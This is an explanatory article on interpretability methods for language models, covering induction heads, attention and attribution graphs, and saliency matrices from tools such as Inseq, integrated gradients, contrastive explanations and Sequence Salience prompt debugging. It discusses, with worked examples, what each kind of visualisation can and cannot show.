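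The solution uses two heads in different layers. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and adds information about that token, so the vector at the first B also records that A came before it. In the second layer, the induction head's query at the second A matches the key at the first B, which contains this record, so the head attends there.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested whether the shift by one token is what matters. Ordinary one-layer models never developed induction heads, and their predictions improved little as a text went on. The researchers then trained one-layer models that blended each token's key with the previous token's key. These models learned to use earlier text much better.

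In a grid, the induction head's dark cells pair the second A with the first B, the second B with the first C, and the second C with the first D. They form a stripe parallel to the main diagonal and three cells below it, or N − 1 cells below it for a repeated passage of N tokens. In a two-column attention diagram, the same weights appear as parallel lines that slope up from the second copy to the first. When the head has no match, its lines lead to the first token. The previous-token head's grid has a stripe just below the diagonal. Neither grid shows that the induction head depends on the previous-token head.

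The stripe also doesn't show which mechanism produced it. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 produces the same stripe by a different method. In this method, an earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies its position, and the induction head attends to the position after that.

### Where the head looks, what it copies and whether the output depends on it

A reader who sees a dark line from the second A to the first B may mistake three claims for one, though each needs its own evidence.

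| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The head looks for the token that followed A | Attention weights on repeated random sequences |
| The head copies B | The head's direct contribution to the output score of B |
| The prediction depends on the head | Predictions with the head removed, compared with removing other heads |

For the first claim, researchers run the model on random tokens and repeat the sequence. In ordinary text, a head might attend to "Sally" because names often follow "Aunt", without having found the earlier "Aunt". Random tokens rule this out. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) defines the induction score for a sequence of N tokens that appears twice as

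I = 1/(N − 1) × Σ a_{i, i−N+1}, summed over i = N + 1, ..., 2N − 1

where a_{i,j} is the attention weight from position i to position j. For A B C D A B C D, the score is the average of the three weights on the stripe. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, it is 0.8. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads score 0.3 or more, and some reach 0.98, according to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), which used 50 random tokens repeated four times.

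The second claim concerns the value vectors. Since every head and feed-forward network adds its result to the token's vector, the output score, or logit, of B splits into one part per component. A head's part is its direct contribution:

contribution to B = u_B · Σ_j α_j f(x_j)

As before, α_j is the attention weight on token j and f(x_j) is its transformed value vector. The new term, u_B, is the vector for B in the matrix that turns final vectors into scores. (Most models also rescale the final vector, a step that Elhage and colleagues leave out.)

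Suppose two heads both put a weight of 0.8 on the first B. In one head, u_B · f(x) is 5, so the first B adds 4 to the score for predicting B again. If the other scores stay the same, this multiplies the odds of B against any other token by about 55. In the other head, u_B · f(x) is 0.1, so the first B adds only 0.08. An attention-line diagram draws both lines equally dark, although only the first head does much copying.

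Elhage and colleagues therefore drew the "logit effect" beside the attention pattern for passages from the first *Harry Potter* book. Olsson and colleagues did the same in an interactive viewer, with attention in red and direct contributions in blue. They also gave each head a copying score from −1 to 1, which measures how much the head raises the logits of the tokens it attends to, relative to the other tokens in the sample. They call a head an induction head only if it attends in the right place and copies.

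They give three examples from a model with 13 billion parameters:

| Head | Attention to the right token | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head looks like a better copier than the literal copying head when judged by attention alone. In a text that gives the same sentence in English, French and German, it attends to the earlier word whose translation comes next. It does not always directly raise the score of the correct translation, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output first. A head with a low direct contribution may therefore still be important.

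Some later researchers have dropped the copying test and use "induction head" to describe only a head's attention pattern. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an experiment in which removing heads in order of their copying scores reduced copying almost steadily from the start. Because nearly all heads seem to contribute to copying, the paper identifies induction heads by their attention alone.

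### What happens when researchers remove the heads

Both scores, like the tests of the coreference heads in BERT, fail to show whether the model uses the head. Olsson and colleagues tested this with more than 50,000 ablations in models of one to six layers. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to improve predictions, by how much lower the prediction error was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. After the early part of training, the difference was about 0.4 nats in models of very different sizes, so the correct token's probability was typically about 1.5 times as high at the later position.

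The researchers removed one head at a time. In small models without feed-forward networks, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Removing a head of another kind usually increased the measured in-context learning, probably because the model became worse at ordinary prediction and so gained more from the earlier text. For small models with feed-forward networks, the researchers claim only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning.

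The main results come from an ablation that keeps every attention pattern fixed. The researchers ran the intact model and recorded its attention weights. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and forced all the other heads to use the recorded weights. This isolates what the head passes on from its effect on where other heads attend. But a previous-token head whose only function is to help an induction head find its target would seem to do nothing in this test, because the induction head would still attend to the right place.

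A comment published with the paper describes a more direct test of the attention pictures. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, replaced the heads' attention in two-layer models with idealized patterns. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending only to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The textbook stripe therefore accounts for most of the induction head's effect, but these rules leave about a quarter of it unexplained.

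Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models. They relied mainly on the fact that induction heads and in-context learning appeared in the same short stretch of training. They acknowledge that other mechanisms could have formed at the same time.

Later ablations show that the answer depends on the task. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) studied eight small open models, whose best induction heads scored from 0.869 to 0.978 on the attention test. Removing the best head of Pythia-70M lowered a measure of copying by 1.41, but removing the feed-forward network in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. Models whose best heads scored higher did not reliably gain more from context. The correlation across the eight models was 0.57, which could easily be chance with so few models.

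In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) removed the heads that copy single tokens, and models then paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated word for word. A separate group of heads, which copies whole words, was still working. Someone who measured only whether the output kept its meaning would have concluded that the token-copying heads hardly mattered.

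Olsson and colleagues' measure also differs from the more common meaning of in-context learning, which is picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), removing induction heads did more damage to the prediction of later tokens, while removing function-vector heads, which pass on a representation of the task, did more damage to learning from examples.

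### Why a head attends to "Sally"

Anthropic's attribution graphs are meant to show a whole computation. Each node is a feature, a pattern in the model's vectors that researchers can label, such as "the name Sally". An arrow shows how much one feature contributed to another or to the output. To keep these contributions simple to calculate, researchers originally treated the attention weights as fixed and added up the effects of all heads. The original graphs therefore didn't show which head carried the information or why it attended where it did.

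Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) show what this can hide in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph had a strong arrow from the first "Sally" to the output. The arrow shows little more than that the model copied the name, and doesn't explain how the model found it.

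Their method treats the vector at each position as a sum of features. The product of query and key is then a sum with one term for each pair of features, plus terms for a fixed bias and for whatever the features don't capture. The largest terms show which pairs contributed most to the head's attention. The researchers also calculate each head's share of every arrow.

For "Aunt Sally", a small group of heads carried the name. They combined a general search for names with a search for names of aunts and uncles. Other heads had earlier moved information from "Aunt" to "Sally", as in the two-layer model, but these heads matched first names with titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." rather than simply attending to the previous token.

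To test the account, the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the key at "Sally" in 3% to 10% of the heads and left the value vectors alone. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is stronger evidence than removing a whole head would give, because it changes only the reason for attending. Later heads probably compensate when one stops attending, which would explain why the researchers had to change so many. When they held the attention of all the other heads fixed, changing fewer than half as many was enough. Removing a single head can therefore make it look less important than it is.

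In another example, the model has to answer whether a banana is yellow, or whether it is red. Features on "banana" feed into the answer in both cases, but one set of heads carries them when the color is right and another set carries them when it is wrong. A graph that adds up the heads hides this difference. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries shifted attention from the first set to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

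### When the words at the ends of a line are the wrong labels

The two tokens joined by an attention line may not explain why the head attends from one to the other. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a head in the same model that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. Although the text contains no earlier "gleam", the head matches the vowel sound at the end of the poem's line and then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would. The induction score misses this kind of match because it counts only identical tokens.

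At the word "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", another head put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a". This would look like noise in a line diagram, but the text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had added information about Zambia to the vector at "a". The later head seems to detect places that do not belong with the others. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

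Other groups have developed ways to explain attention. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the small part of a vector that one component writes and a later head uses to compute where to attend. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides attention scores into readable parts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. The website Neuronpedia (2026) has HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models and offers circuit tracing that includes attention.

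Feature-based diagrams still have important gaps. They explain a token's attention score, but its attention weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. "Sally" could get a large weight because its own score is high or because the scores of other names are low. Kamath and colleagues can inspect negative contributions by hand but have no automatic way to find the important ones. They also ignored the effect of position in the "Aunt Sally" example, although it should matter if a text mentions several aunts. Some of the computation lies in the part of the vectors that the features do not capture. This prevented them from fully tracing how the model identified 1945 as the right answer to a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II.

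### Arcs between words, with named contributions

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) changes the model to make such drawings simpler. Many of the model's internal values must lie between 0 and 1, and training pushes them towards one end or the other, so each unit is usually on or off. For the version in the main drawing, training also penalizes units that tend to be active together. That version predicts about as well as a conventional model of the same size.

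The drawing shows the model continuing "The cat is much bigger". An arc runs from each generated word to the earlier word that its most important attention head reads, and a dashed arc sometimes marks a second head. One dashed arc belongs to an induction head that copies the earlier "cat". Below the arcs are the direct contributions to each word, labeled with the tokens to which each component responds. For the first generated word, "than", the largest are:

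| Component | Contribution to the score of "than" |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward unit active on "longer" and "more" | +2.9 |
| Attention head reading "bigger" | +2.9 |
| Feed-forward unit active on "more", "less" and "weaker" | +1.9 |

The drawing thus shows where a head attends alongside what it contributes. It also includes feed-forward units, which attention diagrams omit. By Oskin's measure, about 15 components account for "than", compared with about 1,200 in the conventional model. The same three components supported "than" in every comparative sentence that Oskin tried.

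The list is sometimes long. For the continuation of "They will never", the contributions are spread over hundreds of components. The results come from models with 125 million parameters, each trained once, so it is unclear whether the method would work in a large chatbot.

Even for "than", the drawing shows only direct contributions. It omits the earlier steps that prepared the vector at "bigger", and it cannot show whether the model would still write "than" without one of the three components. Oskin's ablations give a reason for caution. They include a version trained without the penalty on units that are active together. In that version, removing any one of the feed-forward units that detect a combination of two features typically barely changed the prediction error, but removing all of them raised it by 0.65 nats, which roughly halves the typical probability of the correct token.

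## Saliency matrices for generated text

A saliency matrix estimates how much each input token mattered to each token the model wrote, whatever route the information took through the model. An attention line or an induction stripe shows attention in only one head. Like the 2014 translation grid, the matrix plots words against words, but its cells hold saliency scores instead of attention weights.

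*Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) introduced a Python library of the same name that computes saliency matrices. Most earlier tools dealt with classifiers, which give one answer per text and need only one score per word, whereas a language model needs a new set of scores for every token it writes.

### How Inseq fills the matrix

Inseq has the model write its whole answer and then holds that text fixed. It takes the first output token as the target, scores every token before it and writes the scores into a column. It repeats this for each later output token. Users can also supply an answer and have Inseq score it as if the model had written it. Sarti and colleagues advise caution when the supplied text is very different from what the model would write.

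*Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which the model continues the prompt "To innovate one should" with "think outside the box". The first row below is one row of the saliency matrix. The second row shows the probability of each output token, which Inseq prints under the scores.

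| | think | outside | the | box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency score of "innovate" | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Probability of the output token | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

"Innovate" matters most for the first word of the idiom. The later words depend largely on the idiom's earlier words. For "outside", the generated word "think" already scores 0.47, slightly more than "innovate".

### The triangle of generated tokens

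Each generated token has its own row because it becomes input for the next prediction. A generated token cannot influence itself or an earlier token, so those cells stay empty and the filled ones form a triangle. In a model like GPT-2, this triangle sits below a full rectangle formed by the prompt's rows. For models that read the source text separately, as many translation models do, Inseq keeps the source and output rows apart and lets the user leave out the triangle.

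A saliency map that leaves out the text a model has already generated can hide the main influence on its next token. After a model answered "yes" to "Does 3 + 3 equal 6?", its prediction to stop there depended on that "yes".

Another example from Sarti and colleagues shows how to read the triangle. A translation model turned "The teacher loses her job" into the Dutch "De leraar verliest zijn baan", which means "his job". These are some of the rows:

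| Scored token | De | leraar | verliest | zijn | baan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| her | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| De (the) | | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| leraar (teacher) | | | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| verliest (loses) | | | | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| zijn (his) | | | | | 0.26 |

In the column for "zijn" (his), "teacher" scores only 0.03, while "leraar", its masculine translation in the model's output, scores 0.13. Sarti and colleagues suspect that "leraar" contributed to the mistake. When they replaced it with the gender-neutral "leerkracht", the model gave the correct pronoun "haar" (her) a probability 0.20 higher than it had originally given "zijn". This supports their suspicion, though only for one sentence.

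The highest score in the column is for "her", the word the model got wrong. The scores in this table are lengths, which are never negative, so they show that the choice of "zijn" ("his") was sensitive to "her", but not whether "her" made "zijn" more or less likely. A reader who takes a dark cell to mean support would conclude that "her" caused the model to write "his".

### What normalising hides

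An example in the Inseq documentation shows how much a gradient method's output is processed before it is displayed. The example translates a sentence of 13 tokens into 12 French tokens. For each pair of input and output tokens, the method returns 512 numbers, one for each entry of the input token's vector, or 79,872 in total. By default, Inseq replaces each set of 512 with its Euclidean norm, leaving 156 scores, and then divides each score by the sum of its column so that every column adds up to 1.

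Dividing each column by its total can make columns look alike even when their raw scores are very different. Suppose two input tokens have raw scores of 4 and 1 for one output token, and 0.04 and 0.01 for another. Both columns become 0.8 and 0.2, although the first output token is 100 times as sensitive to the input. The shades can therefore show which input token mattered most to a given output token, but not which output token depended most on the input. For the same reason, adding up a row doesn't reliably measure an input token's influence on the whole answer.

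Normalised columns also tend to get paler towards the end of a long answer, because each column's total is divided among more inputs. After a four-token prompt, the first output token has four inputs with an average score of 0.25, while the 97th has 100 inputs with an average of 0.01. A designer can make the columns comparable by printing each column's sum from before it was normalised.

### Four formulas for a saliency score

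Let q be the number to explain, such as the target token's probability or its output score before the softmax. Let x_i be the vector the model looks up for input token i before the first layer, and let g_i be the gradient of q with respect to x_i. The four most common scores are:

| Method | Score of token i |
|---|---|
| Gradient length | ‖g_i‖ |
| Gradient times input | g_i · x_i |
| Integrated gradients | (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ g_i(b + t(x − b)) dt |
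| Ablation | q(x) − q(x without token i) |

Gradient length measures how sensitive q is to a small change in a token's vector. Gradient times input adds a sign, so it can separate words that favour the target from words that count against it. It estimates how much q would fall if the token's vector shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant throughout.

Integrated gradients, described in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), avoids this assumption. The method starts from a baseline b, which for text can be a vector of zeros for every token, and adds up the gradients along a straight line from b to the real input x. The resulting scores always sum to q(x) − q(b), the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline. The vectors along the line are mixtures that usually correspond to no word, so the method also uses gradients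 from inputs that did not occur in training.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) ablates a token by setting its vector to zero. Other methods delete the token or replace it with another, and the three methods can give different scores.

### Two clue words when one is enough

Suppose a text contains the words "puppy" and "barked", and either one is enough to make a model write "dog". Give each clue word a value of 1, and let the output be the smaller of 1 and their sum:

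q = min(1, puppy + barked)

When both words are present, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network like this to show where scoring methods fail.

Slightly changing the value for either "puppy" or "barked" leaves the sum above 1, so the output stays the same. Both gradients are therefore 0, and so is gradient times input. Removing either word leaves a sum of 1 and an output of 1, so both ablation scores are also 0.

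Integrated gradients raises both values together from 0 to 1. When both values equal t, the output is min(1, 2t). The output rises until t = 0.5 and then stays flat, so the gradient for each word is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. Each word therefore scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the full output of 1.

Removing both words lowers the output from 1 to 0.

| Calculation | puppy | barked | Question it answers |
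|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | Does a slight change to this word matter? |
| Removing one word | 0 | 0 | Does the output need this word when the other is present? |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much does each word add as both grow from nothing? |
| Removing both words | 1 for the pair | 1 for the pair | Does the output need at least one of them? |

All four calculations are correct, but shading the text by either of the first two would leave both clue words unshaded, and a reader might conclude that neither mattered. Redundant clues are common in ordinary text, as in the movie reviews and the questions about sport.

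Integrated gradients can fail in the opposite case, where the output needs both words. Sundararajan and colleagues consider q = min(x₁, x₂), with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. The first input is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs, so it gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0, even though setting the second input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Shapley values, which average the effect of adding each input over all possible orders, give each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective".

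Integrated gradients uses a straight-line path, which is provably the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with identical roles and values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts this as a reason to prefer integrated gradients, but notes that every such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

A study's result can also depend on the formula. Sarti and colleagues had a model translate Turkish sentences about 49 occupations, in which the pronoun "o" can mean "he", "she" or "it". The model chose "she" only five times. They then tested whether the occupation mattered more to the pronoun in jobs where the US workforce was further from an even split between men and women. Kendall's τ was 0.25 with gradient length and 0.22 with gradient times input, both statistically significant. It was 0.09 with integrated gradients, which was not significant.

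### Why "barking" and not "crying"

GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Saliency scores for "barking" usually highlight "from", because it requires a verb ending in "-ing". This is correct but uninteresting, since "from" would fit "crying" and "walking" equally well. A single prediction determines the next word's grammar, topic and tone, so the scores mix the evidence for all three.

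Yin and Neubig separate these decisions by choosing a second word, the foil, and explaining the difference between the two:

q = q(target) − q(foil)

When the foil is "crying", "dog" stands out, and when it is "walking", "stop" does. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose "from" raises the output score of "barking" by 3.0 and that of "crying" by 2.9, while "dog" raises the score of "barking" by 1.0 and lowers that of "crying" by 0.5. The ordinary scores count only the effect on "barking", so "from" ranks above "dog". The contrastive scores subtract the effect on "crying", which leaves 0.1 for "from" and 1.5 for "dog".

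Yin and Neubig compared the two kinds of target using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". Grammar makes "teenagers" the deciding word here. In GPT-2 and a similar model, contrastive scores generally ranked the deciding words higher, and the advantage tended to grow with the distance between the deciding word and the target. The ordinary scores did not always do better than random scores. Ten graduate students also guessed which of two words GPT-2 preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without highlighting, 64.0% with highlighting from gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version, so the practical gain was small.

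A contrastive map needs to be shown with its foil, because a different foil gives a different map of the same prediction. Comparison is also harder when the tokenizer splits the predicted word and the foil differently. The Inseq documentation gives the example of "helpless" and "helpful", which may split into two and three tokens. The 2024 version of Inseq lets users specify which tokens in the two texts correspond.

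Other methods explain the whole answer at once. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) adds up the log probabilities of all the output tokens and explains the total, which gives one score per input token instead of a matrix. It also leaves out punctuation and formatting marks, so its maps cannot show whether the model relied on them. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares the probability of the answer given the prompt with its probability when one prompt token could be any token in the vocabulary. Unlike deletion, this keeps the prompt at its original length.

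### Jacobian Scopes and attention biases

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, start from the model's final vector, which determines the probabilities of all possible next tokens. They measure how far a small change in an input token could push this vector in a chosen direction v:

influence of token i = ‖vᵀ J_i‖

J_i holds the gradient of each entry of the final vector with respect to each entry of x_i. The three scopes use different directions. Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the output score of one chosen word, so it is the same as gradient length with that score as the target. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small step changes the whole set of probabilities most. Temperature Scope uses the direction of the final vector. A longer vector makes the probabilities more concentrated, so this scope measures influence on the model's confidence.

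The last two need no target word, which helps when many continuations are acceptable. When a Llama model translated Dante, the word for "mondo" was almost certainly "world", and the scores were concentrated on "mondo". The model could not translate a later phrase word for word because sentence structure differed between the two languages. Several words could have started the translation of that phrase, and Fisher Scope spread the influence over the source phrase.

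Liu and colleagues tested the scores by setting the vectors of the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and measuring how far the log probability of the correct next token fell. Across six models and two datasets, the best scope did significantly better than the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations. Integrated gradients did better in one, and one was inconclusive. The margins were often small. For the smallest Llama model on English passages, the measure was 1.32 for Fisher Scope, 1.28 for gradient times input, 1.19 for integrated gradients and 0.26 for random tokens. Comparing only the best method on each side also slightly favours the scopes, because there were three scopes and two older methods. Even so, scores computed without the correct word predicted the fall in its log probability as well as scores computed for that word.

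Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, score tokens by changing the model's attention. Their method, attention bias optimization, adds a number α_i to every attention score that token i receives, in all heads and layers. It then searches for the numbers that minimise

−log p(target) + λ Σ σ(α_i)

The first term rewards biases that make the target more likely. The second penalises large biases. In it, σ maps each bias to a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The biases that remain are the saliency scores. Dangal and Shakya gave all function words the same bonus, with no reliable benefit, whereas this method finds a separate value for each token.

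Zhang and colleagues call the scores causal because the method intervenes in the model. But the intervention measures how much extra attention to a token would help, which may differ from how much the model already relied on that token. A token the model relied on could get a small bias if it already had enough attention.

In their main test, the model had to find a password in a long irrelevant text. They measured the share of the total score that fell on the password sentence, the question and the system prompt. With 1,000 tokens, the share in a Mistral model was 45.3% for the new method and 20.4% for the best of the others. With 10,000 tokens, it was 15.4% and 5.6%, so even the new method placed most of its score on irrelevant text. The highlighting can still single out the password when this share is low. If the password scores 0.05 and each of 9,500 irrelevant tokens scores 0.0001, the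 irrelevant text has 95% of the total, but the password's score is 500 times that of any irrelevant token.

The pruning experiment tests the ranking of tokens by deleting the 95% with the lowest scores and asking Qwen3-14B questions about the rest. The model answered 51.2% correctly when the new method scored the tokens and 36.2% with the next best method. One drawback of the new method is the compute needed to run a new search for every example. Another is that scores for the same example can differ between runs.

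### Models reachable only through text

Companies that sell access to their models usually provide neither gradients nor attention weights, as *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out. Without these, users can only study how the prompt affects the answer by changing the prompt and comparing the answers. A chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single comparison is weak evidence that the change in the prompt caused the difference.

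In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) compare whole sets of answers. They replace a token with one of the tokens closest to it in meaning, sample many answers to both the original and the changed prompt, and convert the answers into vectors. A token scores highly if the two sets differ by more than the original answers differ among themselves. In one example, the highlighting on a request for legal advice showed that the answers depended on the person's name, which should have been irrelevant.

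The method measures sensitivity to small changes in wording, so a decisive word may score low if its nearest neighbours mean almost the same thing. With 100 tokens, five neighbours each and 20 samples per changed prompt, the model also has to write 10,000 answers. Rauba and colleagues present illustrative examples but no benchmark comparison with other methods.

A saliency method can save computation by not running the language model at all. In *VISTA*, Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026) look up each word of a prompt in GloVe, a fixed list of word vectors, and add the vectors up. They then remove one word at a time and score the change in the sum. In "The AI system processes natural language effectively", "AI" scores 10.60 and "The" scores 0.0018. Ahmed and colleagues present this as a way to see how generative AI systems prioritise information. But a prompt gets the same highlighting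 whichever model answers it, so the highlighting cannot be evidence about a particular model, even if it looks plausible. The method also ignores word order, so "dog" has the same score in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog".

### Matrices with millions of cells

A 2,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer produce a rectangle of 2 million cells and a triangle of 499,500 cells. At one pixel per cell, the matrix would be 1,000 pixels wide and almost 3,000 high, with no room for labels.

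The amount of computation depends on the formula. Gradient length needs one backward pass through the model for each output token, or 1,000 in total. A backward pass is fairly fast, taking 0.027 seconds in one of Liu and colleagues' examples, compared with 0.069 for the forward pass. Integrated gradients typically needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per target, or 20,000 to 300,000 in total. Ablation takes about 3,000 runs for the full matrix, because removing one token and running the model once over the fixed text gives the new probabilities of all later output tokens.

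Inseq can reduce the computation by scoring only a chosen stretch of the output or by storing the model's numbers less precisely. It also includes a method that finds the output tokens whose predictions change when the supplied documents are missing, and computes scores only for those. Sarti and colleagues tried this on a question about Hawaii. The documents had little effect on the main answer, which suggested that the model could answer without them. When the researchers repeated the question without the documents, the model still answered correctly.

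Another option is to merge cells. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) divides a model's written reasoning into steps and averages the token scores within each pair of steps, so that a long solution fits into a small grid. Averaging can hide a single decisive token. If one token in a 50-token step scores 0.50 and the rest score 0, the step averages 0.01, less than a five-token step in which every token scores 0.02.

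Long reasoning also makes the prompt look unimportant, because the final answer draws mostly on the model's own earlier words. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses the triangular matrix to trace the influence of those words back to the prompt. The points in its graphs are tokens, while those in Anthropic's attribution graphs are features. Suppose the answer gets 0.9 of its score from "Paris" in the reasoning and 0.1 from "France" in the prompt, and "Paris" got 0.8 of its own score from "France". The total for "France" is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. The multiplication assumes that "France" accounts for the same share of what the answer took from "Paris" as it does of the prediction of "Paris", which the matrix cannot show.

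### ELIA's explanations of the heatmap

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application meant to make the matrix readable by having a second model describe it. ELIA uses Inseq to score the text of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The user chooses gradients, integrated gradients or ablation as the scoring method, and ELIA draws the matrix as an interactive heatmap. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, then receives the image and a summary of the highest scores and writes an explanation in plain language.

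ELIA then splits the explanation into separate claims and checks them against the matrix. It confirmed 59 of 68 claims for gradients, 56 of 61 for integrated gradients and 66 of 75 for ablation. Eidt and Feldhus call this measure faithfulness, but it measures how well the description matches the heatmap. If the heatmap misses a redundant clue word, a description that omits the word will still pass.

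ELIA's check may cover only a small part of a claim, as in an example about the capital of France. The heatmap's highest scores included a full stop, "The" and "of". According to the explanation, "of" led the model to "Paris" by helping to connect "capital" to "France". ELIA marked this claim as verified because the average score of "of" was 0.15, above a threshold of 0.08. That average shows that "of" scored fairly high, but not whether it helped to connect "capital" to "France".

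Even with a written explanation, the heatmap received a median ease-of-use rating of 3 out of 5 from 18 computer science students, the lowest rating in the study. Sarti and colleagues advise against using Inseq's explanations in high-risk settings or showing them to end users, because researchers still disagree about how faithful and plausible such scores are. Inseq does not measure faithfulness or plausibility.

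## Debugging a prompt with highlights, and tests against known causes

Developers use saliency scores to find the part of a prompt that made a model go wrong. Google's Sequence Salience, a browser tool released in 2024, lets them do this for prompts too long to show in a readable matrix. The user picks a stretch of the model's output, and the tool shades the text before it. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the tool on a prompt for a restaurant app.

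### Quiche for someone who can't eat eggs

The developer prompts Google's Gemma model to analyse a dish and state whether a guest should order it. The prompt contains three worked examples, all for a guest with a sweet tooth who dislikes onions and garlic. The developer then tries a guest who likes cheese and can't eat eggs. Gemma's output for quiche lorraine describes the dish as a tart with cheese and eggs, but still recommends it: "You might not like it, but it's worth trying."

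To find out why, the developer selects the recommendation as the target. The tool takes the gradient of the model's prediction error on that whole sentence, so a single backward pass gives every earlier token a score. The tool then adds up the scores within each sentence and shades the sentences by their totals. One dark sentence appears in the second worked example, which is about onion soup. In that sentence, the soup is correctly described as containing onions, which the guest dislikes, but the next line reads "You have to try it." The developer concludes that the contradiction is a copy-and-paste mistake, corrects it and runs the prompt again.

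The mistake was in the line below the dark sentence, and the developer found it by reading on. The highlight only suggested that the onion-soup example had influenced the answer about quiche. The rerun tests this by changing only that example. Tenney and colleagues do not report what Gemma answered after the correction. Even a good answer would be limited evidence, since changing almost any line of a prompt can change the output. A developer could check by editing a different example instead, and by trying other dishes that a guest can't eat.

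In a second round, the developer adds two principles to the prompt, one to give a brief analysis and the other to make a clear statement about dietary restrictions. Gemma now writes "Not suitable for you", and the tool shades the principle about dietary restrictions as strongly as Gemma's own analysis of the dish. The changed answer shows that the edit worked, but because the developer added both principles at once, only the shading suggests which one mattered. Removing them one at a time would settle it.

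Changing a prompt can make the map look better without correcting the answer. In another of the case studies, Gemma gets a school maths problem wrong, and the scores are spread evenly over the earlier numbers. When the developer removes some calculation notes from the prompt, the scores concentrate on the numbers needed for the calculation, but Gemma still miscalculates.

Tenney and colleagues write that most saliency methods "do not causally predict model behavior" but offer them as useful heuristics. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), a study of language model failures on realistic benchmarks, similarly recommends finding the prompt tokens that contribute most to a wrong output and rewriting that part of the prompt.

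### Adding up scores favours long sentences

Sequence Salience can group tokens into words, sentences, lines or paragraphs, and the grouping affects which text looks important. Suppose a prompt contains these two sentences, with invented scores:

| Sentence | Token scores | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 0.01 each | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 5 tokens | one of 0.26, four of 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

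The tool would make the long sentence darker, although the only high-scoring token is in the short one. One of the tool's two formulas, gradient length, never gives negative scores, so extra tokens can only add to the total. The other formula, gradient times input, gives positive and negative scores that can cancel out. A sentence with one token at 0.3 and another at −0.3 gets a total of 0 and looks irrelevant.

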